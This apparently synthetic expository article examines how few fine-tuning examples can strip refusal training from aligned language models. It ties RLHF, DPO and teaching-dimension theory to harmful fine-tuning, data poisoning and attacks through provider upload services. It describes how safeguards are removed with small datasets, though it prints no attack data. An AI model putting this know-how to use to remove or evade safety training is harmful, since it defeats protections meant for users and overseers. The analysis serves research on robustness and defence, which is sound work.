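# How few training examples are needed to overturn a learned safety behavior

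## Safety training, fine-tuning and the question of minimal data

In safety training, developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for malware or a scam letter. The resulting model, before any further training, is called an aligned model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, usually to suit it to a particular job, such as answering a company's customers. It changes the same internal numbers that safety training set, so it can weaken or remove the safety behavior the model learned. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, whether or not anyone intended it. How much data is needed to cause it is partly an experimental question and partly a mathematical one, and both depend on how developers train models.

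### The model as a policy

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the software running the model picks one. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

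$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. A rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In these terms, an aligned model is a policy that puts most of its probability on refusals when the prompt is harmful, though some, perhaps very little, remains on compliance. Overturning the behavior means moving probability from refusals to compliant responses.

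The plainest way to move probability is supervised fine-tuning. Someone pairs prompts with the responses they want, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights until those responses become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

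where $m$ is the number of examples, $a_i$ the wanted response, $u_i$ the user's message and $s_i$ any standing instructions that come before it. A response with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to this sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so improbable targets dominate. The formula is indifferent to content: the same procedure can teach refusals or compliance. It also contains nothing about prompts outside the dataset. What the model does with those depends on how the change in weights carries over to them, which the formula leaves open.

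### Training on preferences

Demonstrations are slow to write, and people often find it easier to judge two answers than to compose one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a set of about 33,000, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores with choices:

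$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if $y_w$ scores two points higher, it is about 88%. In the last step, the policy generated answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

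A reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and a policy that chases its scores too far ends up with responses that score well and serve people badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. In general form, the training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

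averaged over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the one from which the round of training starts, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favors responses that the reference policy makes rare. Suppose a model has only two responses to a harmful prompt and refuses with probability 0.99. Training that reverses the odds, so that it complies with probability 0.99, moves it a divergence of about 4.5. If the model had complied only once in a thousand at the start, reaching the same end point would take about 6.8. So a refusal that is ten times firmer, measured by how rarely it fails, is only about half as far again from being overturned.

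Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Researchers proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) because RLHF is complex and often unstable. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces, starts from the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

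This is the reference policy with each response weighted up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the two policies. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference between two rewards matters, so $Z(x)$, which is the same for both responses, cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimize directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses:

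$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Each step widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference policy, and the updates are largest for pairs that the current policy still ranks in the wrong order.

The penalty in RLHF and DPO discourages departures from the reference policy's behavior, but only during the round of training that includes it. If someone later fine-tunes the aligned model with the plain supervised objective, no term in that objective keeps the new policy near the old one unless they add one.

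### What refusal training does

Developers use these general methods to train refusals by choosing the prompts and how responses are judged. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something harmful, and to prioritize harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A year later, Meta's developers added training for safety, which they describe in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe behavior, along with safe answers, and the team included these demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning. Other annotators compared pairs of responses for safety. The team trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because a single model had difficulty performing well on both.

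In one example, an early version of the model was asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars and wrote one in the voice of a traveler who had just been robbed. After safety RLHF, the model declined, called such emails unethical and possibly illegal, and offered to help with honest correspondence. To test the effect of the amount of safety data, the team trained six variants with between none and all of roughly 100,000 safety samples, keeping about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed. As safety data increased, the worst responses gradually disappeared and average helpfulness held steady. The model also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, although it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts.

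Recent recipes are larger and have more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models with public training data. The supervised dataset for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model contains 2,268,468 prompts, of which 89,642 (about 4%) are for safety. DPO and a round of reinforcement learning follow, and the model's average on a set of safety tests rises from 65.8 after the supervised stage to 70.7 at the end.

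Some developers have also moved away from outright refusal as the goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that a yes-or-no boundary is brittle, especially for questions with both innocent and harmful uses. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for whatever help the model can safely offer. A model trained this way may answer part of a borderline question, so counting refusals is a less complete measure of its safety than of Llama 2's.

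### Who can train the model afterwards

One way to fine-tune an aligned model is through its provider. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to the result, but not to the weights. When Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes over the data. The provider can inspect the dataset, choose the training procedure, test the finished model and refuse to serve it.

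Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, faces none of these checks. They can choose any training procedure, retry after a failure, and switch off any filters the developer shipped with the model. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, nevertheless warned policymakers against distinguishing sharply between open models and closed models that customers can fine-tune. They considered the risks nearly the same because they had found the closed models' safeguards just as easy and cheap to remove.

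OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies are expanding access. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service lets customers train open-weight models of between 4 billion and 1 trillion parameters on rented infrastructure, with their own data and training objective (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026). Tinker combines features of both settings, because the company runs the hardware and could in principle monitor its use, but a customer it turned away could download many of the same models elsewhere. Open-weight models also matter more than when they trailed far behind the leading closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the lag at less than a year.

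### Three meanings of "how few"

Safety training uses thousands to millions of examples, but Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ten were enough to undo much of it. Experiments in *RefusalGuard* (2026) repeated the finding on newer open models. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) treats it as established that both closed and open models lose refusal after training on a small number of harmful examples. Henderson and colleagues identified the difference in resources needed to add and remove safeguards as a subject for further research.

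The contrast is a little less stark than it looks, because developers used thousands to millions of examples but nobody has shown that they needed that many. Meta's team noticed that Llama 2 generalized quickly from safe demonstrations and stopped collecting them after a few thousand. Developers also want a model that does more than refuse. It should withstand clever phrasing, handle borderline cases and still answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a Meta test prompt asking for a Christmas Crack recipe. An attacker who only wants to remove the refusals can ignore these other goals. Ten is still a startlingly small number, but what it implies depends on what "how few examples are needed" means.

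One meaning of "minimal data" is the smallest dataset that would overturn the safety behavior. Finding it for certain would require someone who knows the aligned model's weights and exact training procedure, and who can correctly predict the result of training on any dataset. Theorists call a dataset that brings a given learner to a given target a teaching set, and they call the size of the smallest one the teaching dimension. Real attackers know less and search less thoroughly, so the datasets they find may be larger than necessary.

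When data is random, the minimum is the number of examples someone must draw from a source, without picking among them, to have a high probability of overturning the safety behavior. This is the relevant number for a company that fine-tunes a model in good faith. It can be much larger than the number needed when examples are chosen. If one example in a hundred is enough on its own, someone who can choose needs only that one, while someone drawing at random needs 299 to have a 95% chance of including one. The source of the data also matters. Qi and colleagues found that even ordinary instruction data, not assembled to do harm, weakened safety, though less than explicitly harmful data did. Earlier work reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that the choice of examples matters within harmless data too.

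"How few" can also mean the minimum that anyone would need, however well informed. This is a lower bound, a number of examples below which every possible dataset fails. Experiments are poorly suited to finding it. Success with ten examples establishes an upper bound by showing that ten are enough for that model, procedure and test of success, but three might have been enough too. If three examples fail, a different three might still have worked. Ruling out every dataset of a given size takes a proof, and a proof needs assumptions about how the learner responds to data that are hard to verify for a real language model. Yet a provider who wanted to guarantee safety by capping the number of examples a customer may upload would need this lower bound, while an attacker needs only an upper bound small enough to be practical.

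## The teaching dimension: the smallest training set that fixes what a learner learns

For learners much simpler than a language model, researchers have proved that certain training sets are the smallest that work. These proofs come from the branch of learning theory that studies teaching. Most work in learning theory concerns how many examples a learner needs when they are drawn at random. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) worked out how many it needs when a teacher who already knows the answer chooses them. Shinohara and Miyano independently developed much the same idea.

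An attacker, like a teacher, has a result in mind and can choose data to produce it, so the teaching dimension is a natural starting point for asking how few examples an attack needs. But the number is easy to misread, because it depends heavily on how the learner uses its examples and on how precisely the teacher wants to fix the outcome.

### Teaching by elimination

Goldman and Kearns consider a learner that has to identify a rule. The rule sorts a set of instances into positive and negative, and the learner starts with a list $C$ of rules that might be the right one. An example is an instance together with its correct label, and any rule that gets an example wrong drops off the list. A teaching set for a rule $c$ is a set of examples after which $c$ alone remains. The teaching dimension of $c$ is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the whole list is that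 of its hardest rule:

$$\mathrm{TD}(c, C) = \min\{\,|T| : c \text{ is the only rule in } C \text{ consistent with } T\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \mathrm{TD}(c, C)$$

This definition assumes nothing about which of the surviving rules a learner would favor. Goldman and Kearns required a teaching set to work on any learner whose answer agrees with the examples, in order to rule out collusion. If teacher and learner could agree beforehand that showing the fifth instance means "the fifth rule on the list", one example would be enough to teach any rule, and the measure would be useless.

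Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, give a small case. The instances are the integers from 1 to 10, and a classifier with threshold $\theta$ labels a number positive if it is at least $\theta$ and negative otherwise. Letting $\theta$ run from 1 to 11 gives eleven classifiers. To teach $\theta = 9$, two examples are enough: showing that 8 is negative eliminates thresholds 1 to 8, and showing that 9 is positive eliminates 10 and 11. One example is not enough, because it limits the threshold from one side only. The thresholds at the ends of the range need just one example, since only $\theta = 1$ makes 1 positive and only $\theta = 11$ makes 10 negative. Thresholds 1 and 11 therefore have a teaching dimension of 1, and the nine in between have a teaching dimension of 2.

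If the examples are instead drawn at random, with each integer equally likely on every draw, the learner cannot settle on 9 until both 8 and 9 have come up. This takes 15 draws on average, and 35 draws are needed for a 95% chance of getting both.

A teacher's advantage over random examples grows with the precision required. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples. If it can choose which points to ask about, it needs only about 10, since each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher already knows where the threshold is, so it needs to give only two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above. Two would still be enough if the required precision were a millionth.

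Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard even for a teacher who knows everything relevant. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this problem is equivalent to minimum set cover, which is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. The teaching dimension therefore describes a teacher with unlimited computing time.

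Some very simple lists of rules are as hard to teach as possible. Take $n$ instances, one rule that labels all of them positive, and $n$ more rules that each label a different instance negative and the rest positive. To teach the all-positive rule, the teacher has to eliminate each of the others, and the only example that eliminates a given rule is the instance it labels negative. The teaching set therefore contains all $n$ instances. Yet this list is easy to learn from random examples by the standard measure of difficulty, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of instances that the rules can label in every possible combination. Here it is 1. The two results are compatible because learning from random examples allows a small error, such as being wrong about one instance in a thousand, while teaching in Goldman and Kearns's sense allows none.

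Their example applies directly to refusals if the instances are harmful prompts and "positive" means that the model complies. A learner that considered every rule of the form "comply with everything except this one prompt" possible would need an example for every harmful prompt before it was certain to comply with all of them. Qi and colleagues undid much of a model's safety training with ten examples. A large neural network can certainly represent rules with exceptions, so ten examples probably had this effect because of which rule training selects among the many that fit them, not because few rules were possible. The classic teaching dimension leaves out this selection by design.

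### Learners that minimize a loss

The omission becomes a serious defect when the instances are real numbers instead of integers. If 8 is negative and 9 is positive, the threshold could be 8.5, 8.7 or any other number between them. Moving the two examples closer together narrows the interval but still leaves infinitely many possible thresholds. No finite set of examples singles out one threshold, so the teaching dimension is infinite for every target. Liu and Zhu found this counterintuitive, because in practice it is easy to teach a threshold to a standard learning algorithm. A support vector machine, for instance, puts the threshold midway between the nearest negative and positive examples, so one of each, at equal distances from the target, is enough to teach it the target exactly.

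Liu and Zhu therefore redefined the teaching dimension for a particular learning algorithm. It is the size of the smallest training set from which that algorithm returns the target and nothing else. They worked it out for linear learners, which describe each instance by a list of $d$ numbers $x$, hold a weight for each number, and base their prediction on the weighted sum $x \cdot \theta$. Training chooses the weights that minimize a loss plus a penalty:

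$$\hat\theta(D) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i \cdot \theta,\, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the weights do on example $i$. The penalty grows with the squared length of the weight vector, so it pulls the weights toward zero. The regularization strength $\lambda$ sets how strong that pull is.

The three learners differ in their loss. Ridge regression predicts a number and uses the squared error. The other two are classifiers with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and their losses depend on the margin $m = y\,(x \cdot \theta)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct and larger when it is correct by more. A support vector machine uses the loss $\max(1 - m, 0)$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. Logistic regression uses $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct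 label. This is a two-outcome version of the loss that developers use to fine-tune language models.

Each learner comes in two versions, since many classifiers add a constant, called the bias term, to the weighted sum, and the penalty usually leaves that constant alone. Liu and Zhu obtained the following teaching dimensions, where $\theta^*$ is the target, $w^*$ is the target without its bias term, and the half-brackets mean rounding up:

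| What the teacher wants to fix | Ridge regression | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, no bias term | 1 | $\lceil \lambda \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 \rceil$ | $\lceil \lambda \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 / \tau_{\max} \rceil$ |
| Exact weights, with bias term | 2 | $2\lceil \lambda \lVert w^*\rVert^2 / 2 \rceil$ | $2\lceil \lambda \lVert w^*\rVert^2 / (2\tau_{\max}) \rceil$ |
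| Decision boundary, no bias term | – | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary, with bias term | – | 2 | 2 |

The constant $\tau_{\max}$ is the maximum of $t/(1+e^t)$, about 0.2785. For exact weights with a bias term, the entries for the two classifiers are upper bounds that could be one too high. All the other entries are exact. For each of these, Liu and Zhu proved that no smaller set works and constructed a set of that size that does.

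No entry in the table depends on the number of weights, so a classifier with a million weights takes no more examples to teach than one with ten, provided that $\lambda$ and the length of the target stay the same. By contrast, the VC dimension of linear classifiers with a bias term is $d + 1$, which rises with every added weight.

### Why there is a minimum at all

Liu and Zhu's first lower bound comes from counting degrees of freedom. If the penalty does not cover a direction in weight space, only the examples can determine the learner's position along it, and each example can fix at most one direction. If the penalty covers $r$ of the $d$ directions, the teacher needs at least $d - r$ examples, plus one more when the target's penalized part is not zero. With a penalty on every weight, this total is one example. An unpenalized bias term raises it to two, which explains the 2s in the table.

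If nothing is penalized, the bound for linear learners equals the number of weights, because with fewer examples many settings of the weights minimize the loss equally well. A linear learner with 7 billion weights would need at least 7 billion examples to be taught an exact setting. A language model is not linear, and fine-tuning it ends at one particular setting however few examples there are, because training starts from existing weights, changes them step by step and stops. The bound therefore gives little reason to think that removing a penalty makes a language model harder to redirect.

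Their second lower bound concerns the strength of the penalty, and it matters more for safety. At the minimum, the examples' combined pull on the weights exactly balances the pull of the penalty. For a classifier without a bias term, the condition is

$$\lambda\, \theta^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

where $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss on example $i$ would still fall if its margin grew. Multiplying both sides by $\theta^*$ gives

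$$\lambda \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, m_i$$

The examples' contributions must add up to the left side, and each contribution has a maximum. In a support vector machine, $g_i$ is 1 while the margin is below 1 and drops to 0 once the margin is above 1, so the product $g_i m_i$ never exceeds 1. In logistic regression, $g_i = 1/(1 + e^{m_i})$, so the product is $m_i/(1 + e^{m_i})$, which peaks at about 0.2785 when the margin is about 1.28. Dividing the left side by the maximum contribution gives the entries in the table.

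Making an example more extreme does not get around this limit. Doubling the length of $x_i$ doubles its margin, but it also brings the loss closer to zero, where the example has almost no effect on the learned weights. Ridge regression has no such limit because its labels can be any number. The teacher can give a single example as much influence as needed by exaggerating its label, so one example is always enough.

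### Fixing a whole model and changing a decision

If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the target weight vector has length 10, with no bias term, then $\lambda \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 = 0.1 \times 100 = 10$. Teaching these exact weights to a support vector machine takes 10 examples. Logistic regression needs $10 / 0.2785 \approx 35.9$, which rounds up to 36. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 would increase these counts to 100 and 360, and doubling the target's length instead would roughly quadruple them.

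If the teacher cares only about which instances the classifier labels positive, one example is enough for either learner. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the sign of every weighted sum unchanged, so the teacher can choose a shorter weight vector that makes identical decisions and takes fewer examples to teach. For the support vector machine, one example is enough if the vector's length is at most about 3.16, which brings $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ down to 1 or less. For logistic regression, the length has to be at most about 1.67. The shorter vector also makes logistic regression less confident, so its probabilities differ from those of the original target.

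In general, when any model in a target set $S$ counts as success, the teacher needs only as many examples as the easiest member requires:

$$\mathrm{TD}(S, \mathcal{A}) = \min_{\theta \in S} \mathrm{TD}(\theta, \mathcal{A})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm. Adding models to the set can lower the number of examples needed but never raise it. Someone who wants a language model to stop refusing doesn't need exact values for its weights, because a vast number of settings would work. So changing a decision usually takes fewer examples than determining a whole model, and sometimes far fewer.

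If 36 examples are enough to teach one model that complies, then 36 are enough to overturn the refusals. But a proof that 35 examples cannot teach that model doesn't protect a provider, because another compliant model may need only one example. A provider could rely on a lower bound only if it held for every model in the target set.

The learners in the table also differ from an aligned model because the penalty draws their weights toward zero, where they favor neither decision. Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has a strong tendency to refuse. We can represent this in the support vector machine by changing the penalty to $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$, which draws the weights toward a starting point $\theta_0$. Suppose that $\lambda$ is still 0.1, $\theta_0$ has length 10, and the teacher wants to reverse every decision that the starting weights make. An example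 of length $R$ can shift the weights by at most $R/\lambda$, and the weights must move past zero, a distance of more than 10. The teacher therefore needs more than $\lambda \lVert\theta_0\rVert / R = 1/R$ examples. One example of length 1.1 can be enough, but if no example can be longer than 0.1, the teacher needs 11.

A strong initial tendency does not by itself mean that many examples are needed to reverse it. Liu and Zhu let their teacher construct any example, of any length, so one example is always enough to reverse this classifier, however large $\lambda$ is. A stronger penalty raises the number only when something limits how much one example can change the classifier. Later bounds on the preference data needed to redirect a policy build on the same kind of calculation, and they also depend on which examples are allowed.

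### Teaching as the inverse of learning

A learning algorithm takes a dataset and returns a model. Machine teaching runs the problem backwards, starting from the desired model and looking for a dataset that will produce it. Zhu and colleagues write it as one optimization problem nested inside another. In one version, the teacher solves

$$\min_{D}\ \text{cost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{risk}(\hat\theta) \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat\theta = \mathcal{A}(D)$$

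The risk measures how far the trained model falls short of what the teacher wants, and $\epsilon$ is the largest shortfall the teacher will accept. If the cost is the number of examples and the teacher accepts only the exact target, the minimum cost is the teaching dimension. The inner problem, $\hat\theta = \mathcal{A}(D)$, is ordinary training. It makes the outer problem difficult because judging a dataset requires working out what training on it would do.

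Zhu and colleagues compare the learning algorithm to a decoder. The teacher has to encode a message, the target model, as a dataset that this decoder will turn back into the message. They illustrate this with ridge regression on a single weight. Suppose the target weight is 10 and the teacher shows the learner an input of 1. The truthful label is 10, and a learner without a penalty would learn the correct weight from it. A ridge penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ shrinks the learned weight to about 9.1, so the teacher has to label the example 11 instead. The label needed depends on $\lambda$, so a teacher who does not know $\lambda$ cannot teach the target weight exactly.

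The label of 11 is false in that the target model would have predicted 10. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every instance as the target model would, from a lying teacher, who can use any label. They also distinguish teachers who can invent instances from those who must select them from a fixed pool, such as a collection of real photographs. Restricting the teacher never makes the smallest sufficient training set smaller, and can make it much larger. Liu and Zhu's numbers are for the least restricted teacher, who can invent both instances and labels.

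The order of examples can also matter. The learners in Liu and Zhu's table treat their data as a set, so shuffling it changes nothing. Developers train language models by gradient descent on one small batch after another, and the same examples in a different order can lead to different weights. The teacher then has to choose a sequence, so a teaching dimension defined for sets applies only roughly.

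Security researchers know one form of machine teaching as data poisoning, in which an attacker alters someone else's training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that keeps adjusting to the mail it receives. An attacker who knows the algorithm can send specially designed messages that shift the filter's threshold until certain spam gets through. In the formal version, the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to a dataset $D$ and minimizes

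$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert + \eta\, \lVert\delta\rVert, \qquad \hat\theta = \mathcal{A}(D + \delta)$$

The first term is the distance from the model the attacker wants. The second is the size of the change, which the attacker keeps small to avoid detection, and $\eta$ sets the weight given to stealth. Liu and Zhu proposed using the teaching dimension to measure how difficult such attacks are.

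Harmful fine-tuning only partly fits this description. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model supplies the entire dataset and has nobody to hide from, so only the number of examples and the cost of training matter. An attacker who uploads data to a provider that inspects it must also avoid detection, and the smallest effective dataset may be too conspicuous to use. A company that damages its model's safety by accident did not choose its examples for that purpose, so the teaching dimension gives only a lower bound on the number of examples involved.

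### Learners that expect to be taught

Goldman and Kearns's learner ignores the fact that a teacher chose its examples. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) studies learners that use this fact. Suppose that at most one of $n$ instances is positive. A classic teacher must show all $n$ to teach that none is positive. A learner that expects a helpful teacher can conclude this from one negative example, because a helpful teacher would have shown the positive instance if there were one. For rules that require certain yes-or-no variables to have certain values, the classic teaching dimension with $m$ variables is $2^m$, or 1,024 for ten variables, while the cooperative version needs two examples for any $m$. The cooperative version doesn't use the prearranged codes that Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude.

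For their second measure, the recursive teaching dimension, the teacher sets aside the rules that are easiest to teach, then the easiest of those that remain, and so on until none are left. The measure is the size of the largest teaching set used along the way. It stays much closer to the VC dimension than the classic measure does. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (Simon, 2025) reviews the known results. The recursive teaching dimension grows at most in proportion to the square of the VC dimension, and for at least one list of rules it is at least 5/3 of the VC dimension. When Simon wrote, it was still unknown whether a constant multiple of the VC dimension is always enough. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) lists as open whether another cooperative measure, the non-clashing teaching dimension, can ever exceed the VC dimension. There has been faster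 progress on a related question, with Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) publishing a proof found by a system of AI agents in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*. It shows that a learner can recover all the labels in a dataset from a subset whose size is roughly the square of the VC dimension, plus a few extra bits.

Simon describes an equivalent formulation of the cooperative measures that is closer to ordinary training, which has no step for inferring why someone chose the examples. In preference-based teaching, the learner ranks all the rules in advance and returns the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The teacher then has to eliminate only the other rules that rank at least as high as the target. For finite lists of rules, the best ranking gives exactly the recursive teaching dimension. A support vector machine has a built-in ranking that places wider margins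 higher, which is why it needs only two examples on the real line. If training a language model favors "comply with everything" over "comply with everything except these prompts", the teacher needs no examples to rule out the exceptions. The cooperative numbers are still a best case, because they assume a ranking that suits the teacher, while a real learner's ranking depends on its architecture and training.

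### Teachers who do not know the learner

Every number so far is for a teacher who knows the learning algorithm and which models it could produce. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher who lacks this knowledge. The teacher knows the correct label of every instance and that the learner can represent the correct rule, but does not know what other rules the learner might consider.

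If this teacher also cannot question the learner, then in the worst case it can do no better than provide random examples. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a case in which each instance has $k$ numerical features and the learner sets a threshold on only one of them, but the teacher does not know which one. If the teacher knew the feature, two examples would be enough, one just on each side of the boundary. But each feature has a different pair of instances nearest the boundary. The construction uses $2k$ instances, arranged so that no two pairs share an instance. If the teacher leaves out any instance, a learner that uses the corresponding feature can mislabel it. With 500 features, the teacher therefore needs all 1,000 examples, instead of the two it would need if it knew which feature mattered.

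The result changes completely if the teacher can test the learner between lessons. In each round, the learner returns a classifier that agrees with every example it has received. The teacher cannot look inside this classifier but can try it on any instance and see where it goes wrong. The teacher keeps a weight for each instance and raises the weights of those that the classifier gets wrong. The higher an instance's weight, the more likely it is to become the next teaching example. Let $t$ be the size of the smallest teaching set, $|X|$ the number of instances, $|H|$ the number of rules the learner might consider, and $\delta$ the probability of failure that the teacher will tolerate. The expected number of teaching examples is then at most

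$$\big(1 + t \log_2 (2|X|)\big)\left(\ln |H| + \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With a million instances, a million possible rules, an optimal teaching set of two and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 720 examples. A teacher who could not ask questions might have to supply all one million instances.

The method tries every instance on every intermediate classifier, so in this case it could require around 42 million questions. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner must test or teach every instance, because the learner could still be wrong about any instance the teacher skips. Partial knowledge of the learner makes teaching easier. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied a teacher who knows the learner's algorithm but represents the data differently and cannot fully observe the learner's model.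 They found that such a teacher could speed up the learner's training by questioning the learner.

People who attack language models usually know more than the teacher in the negative result, who can neither inspect nor query the learner. Someone who uses a provider's fine-tuning service can query the finished model and try again with different data. Someone with an open-weight model can inspect everything. The closest case to that teacher is someone who plants text on public web pages hoping that a developer will train on it, and even that person can experiment on similar models first. So it would be risky for a provider to assume that attackers will need large datasets because its training procedure is secret.

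Dasgupta and colleagues also used their method to shrink existing training sets for real learning algorithms. On 4,000 artificial points arranged in two crescents, a support vector machine's boundary depended on 123 points. The method found 19 that gave essentially the same classifier, and the first two alone brought accuracy above 75%. On MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it selected 4,445 images. Every run stopped once accuracy came within 0.01 of the accuracy from training on the full dataset. The teacher in these tests had to reproduce nearly all of a classifier's decisions using only examples from a fixed pool, which is much more demanding than reversing one decision with examples created for that purpose.

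## What counts as overturning a behavior, and what counts as one example

To carry the teaching dimension over to fine-tuning, the definition has to include the model that training starts from. Let $\theta_0$ be the aligned model's weights, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be a training procedure that takes starting weights and a dataset and returns new weights. If $T$ is the target set, the smallest number of examples that can overturn the behavior is

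$$N(T) = \min\{\,|D| : \mathcal{A}(\theta_0, D) \in T\,\}$$

and any dataset of that size that works is a minimal redirecting set. If the aligned model is already in $T$, the number is zero. If no dataset works, it is infinite.

Zhu and colleagues allow for targets of this kind. Their teacher can measure failure by the trained model's errors on an evaluation set, without targeting particular weights. Their data poisoner can aim for any yes-or-no condition on the trained model, and $T$ is then the set of models that meet it. They also consider the reverse problem, where they limit the number of examples and ask how close to the goal a teacher can get. An attacker faces this version when the provider caps the size of uploads.

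### From one exact policy to a refusal rate

The strictest target set contains a single policy. A looser one contains every policy within some distance $\varepsilon$ of that policy, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any group of responses. The loosest contains every policy whose refusal rate on unseen harmful requests is below a threshold.

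A small calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with harmful prompts, and it refuses with probability 0.99. Its log-odds of complying are $\ln(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.6$. Suppose also that one training example can raise these log-odds by at most 1.

| Target set | Log-odds needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with probability exactly 0.99 | 4.6 | 10 |
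| Within 0.05 of that policy | at least 2.75 | 8 |
| Refuses less than half the time | above 0 | 5 |

The limit of 1 is invented, and real updates vary in size. But the number still halves even though all three rows use the same model, procedure and examples.

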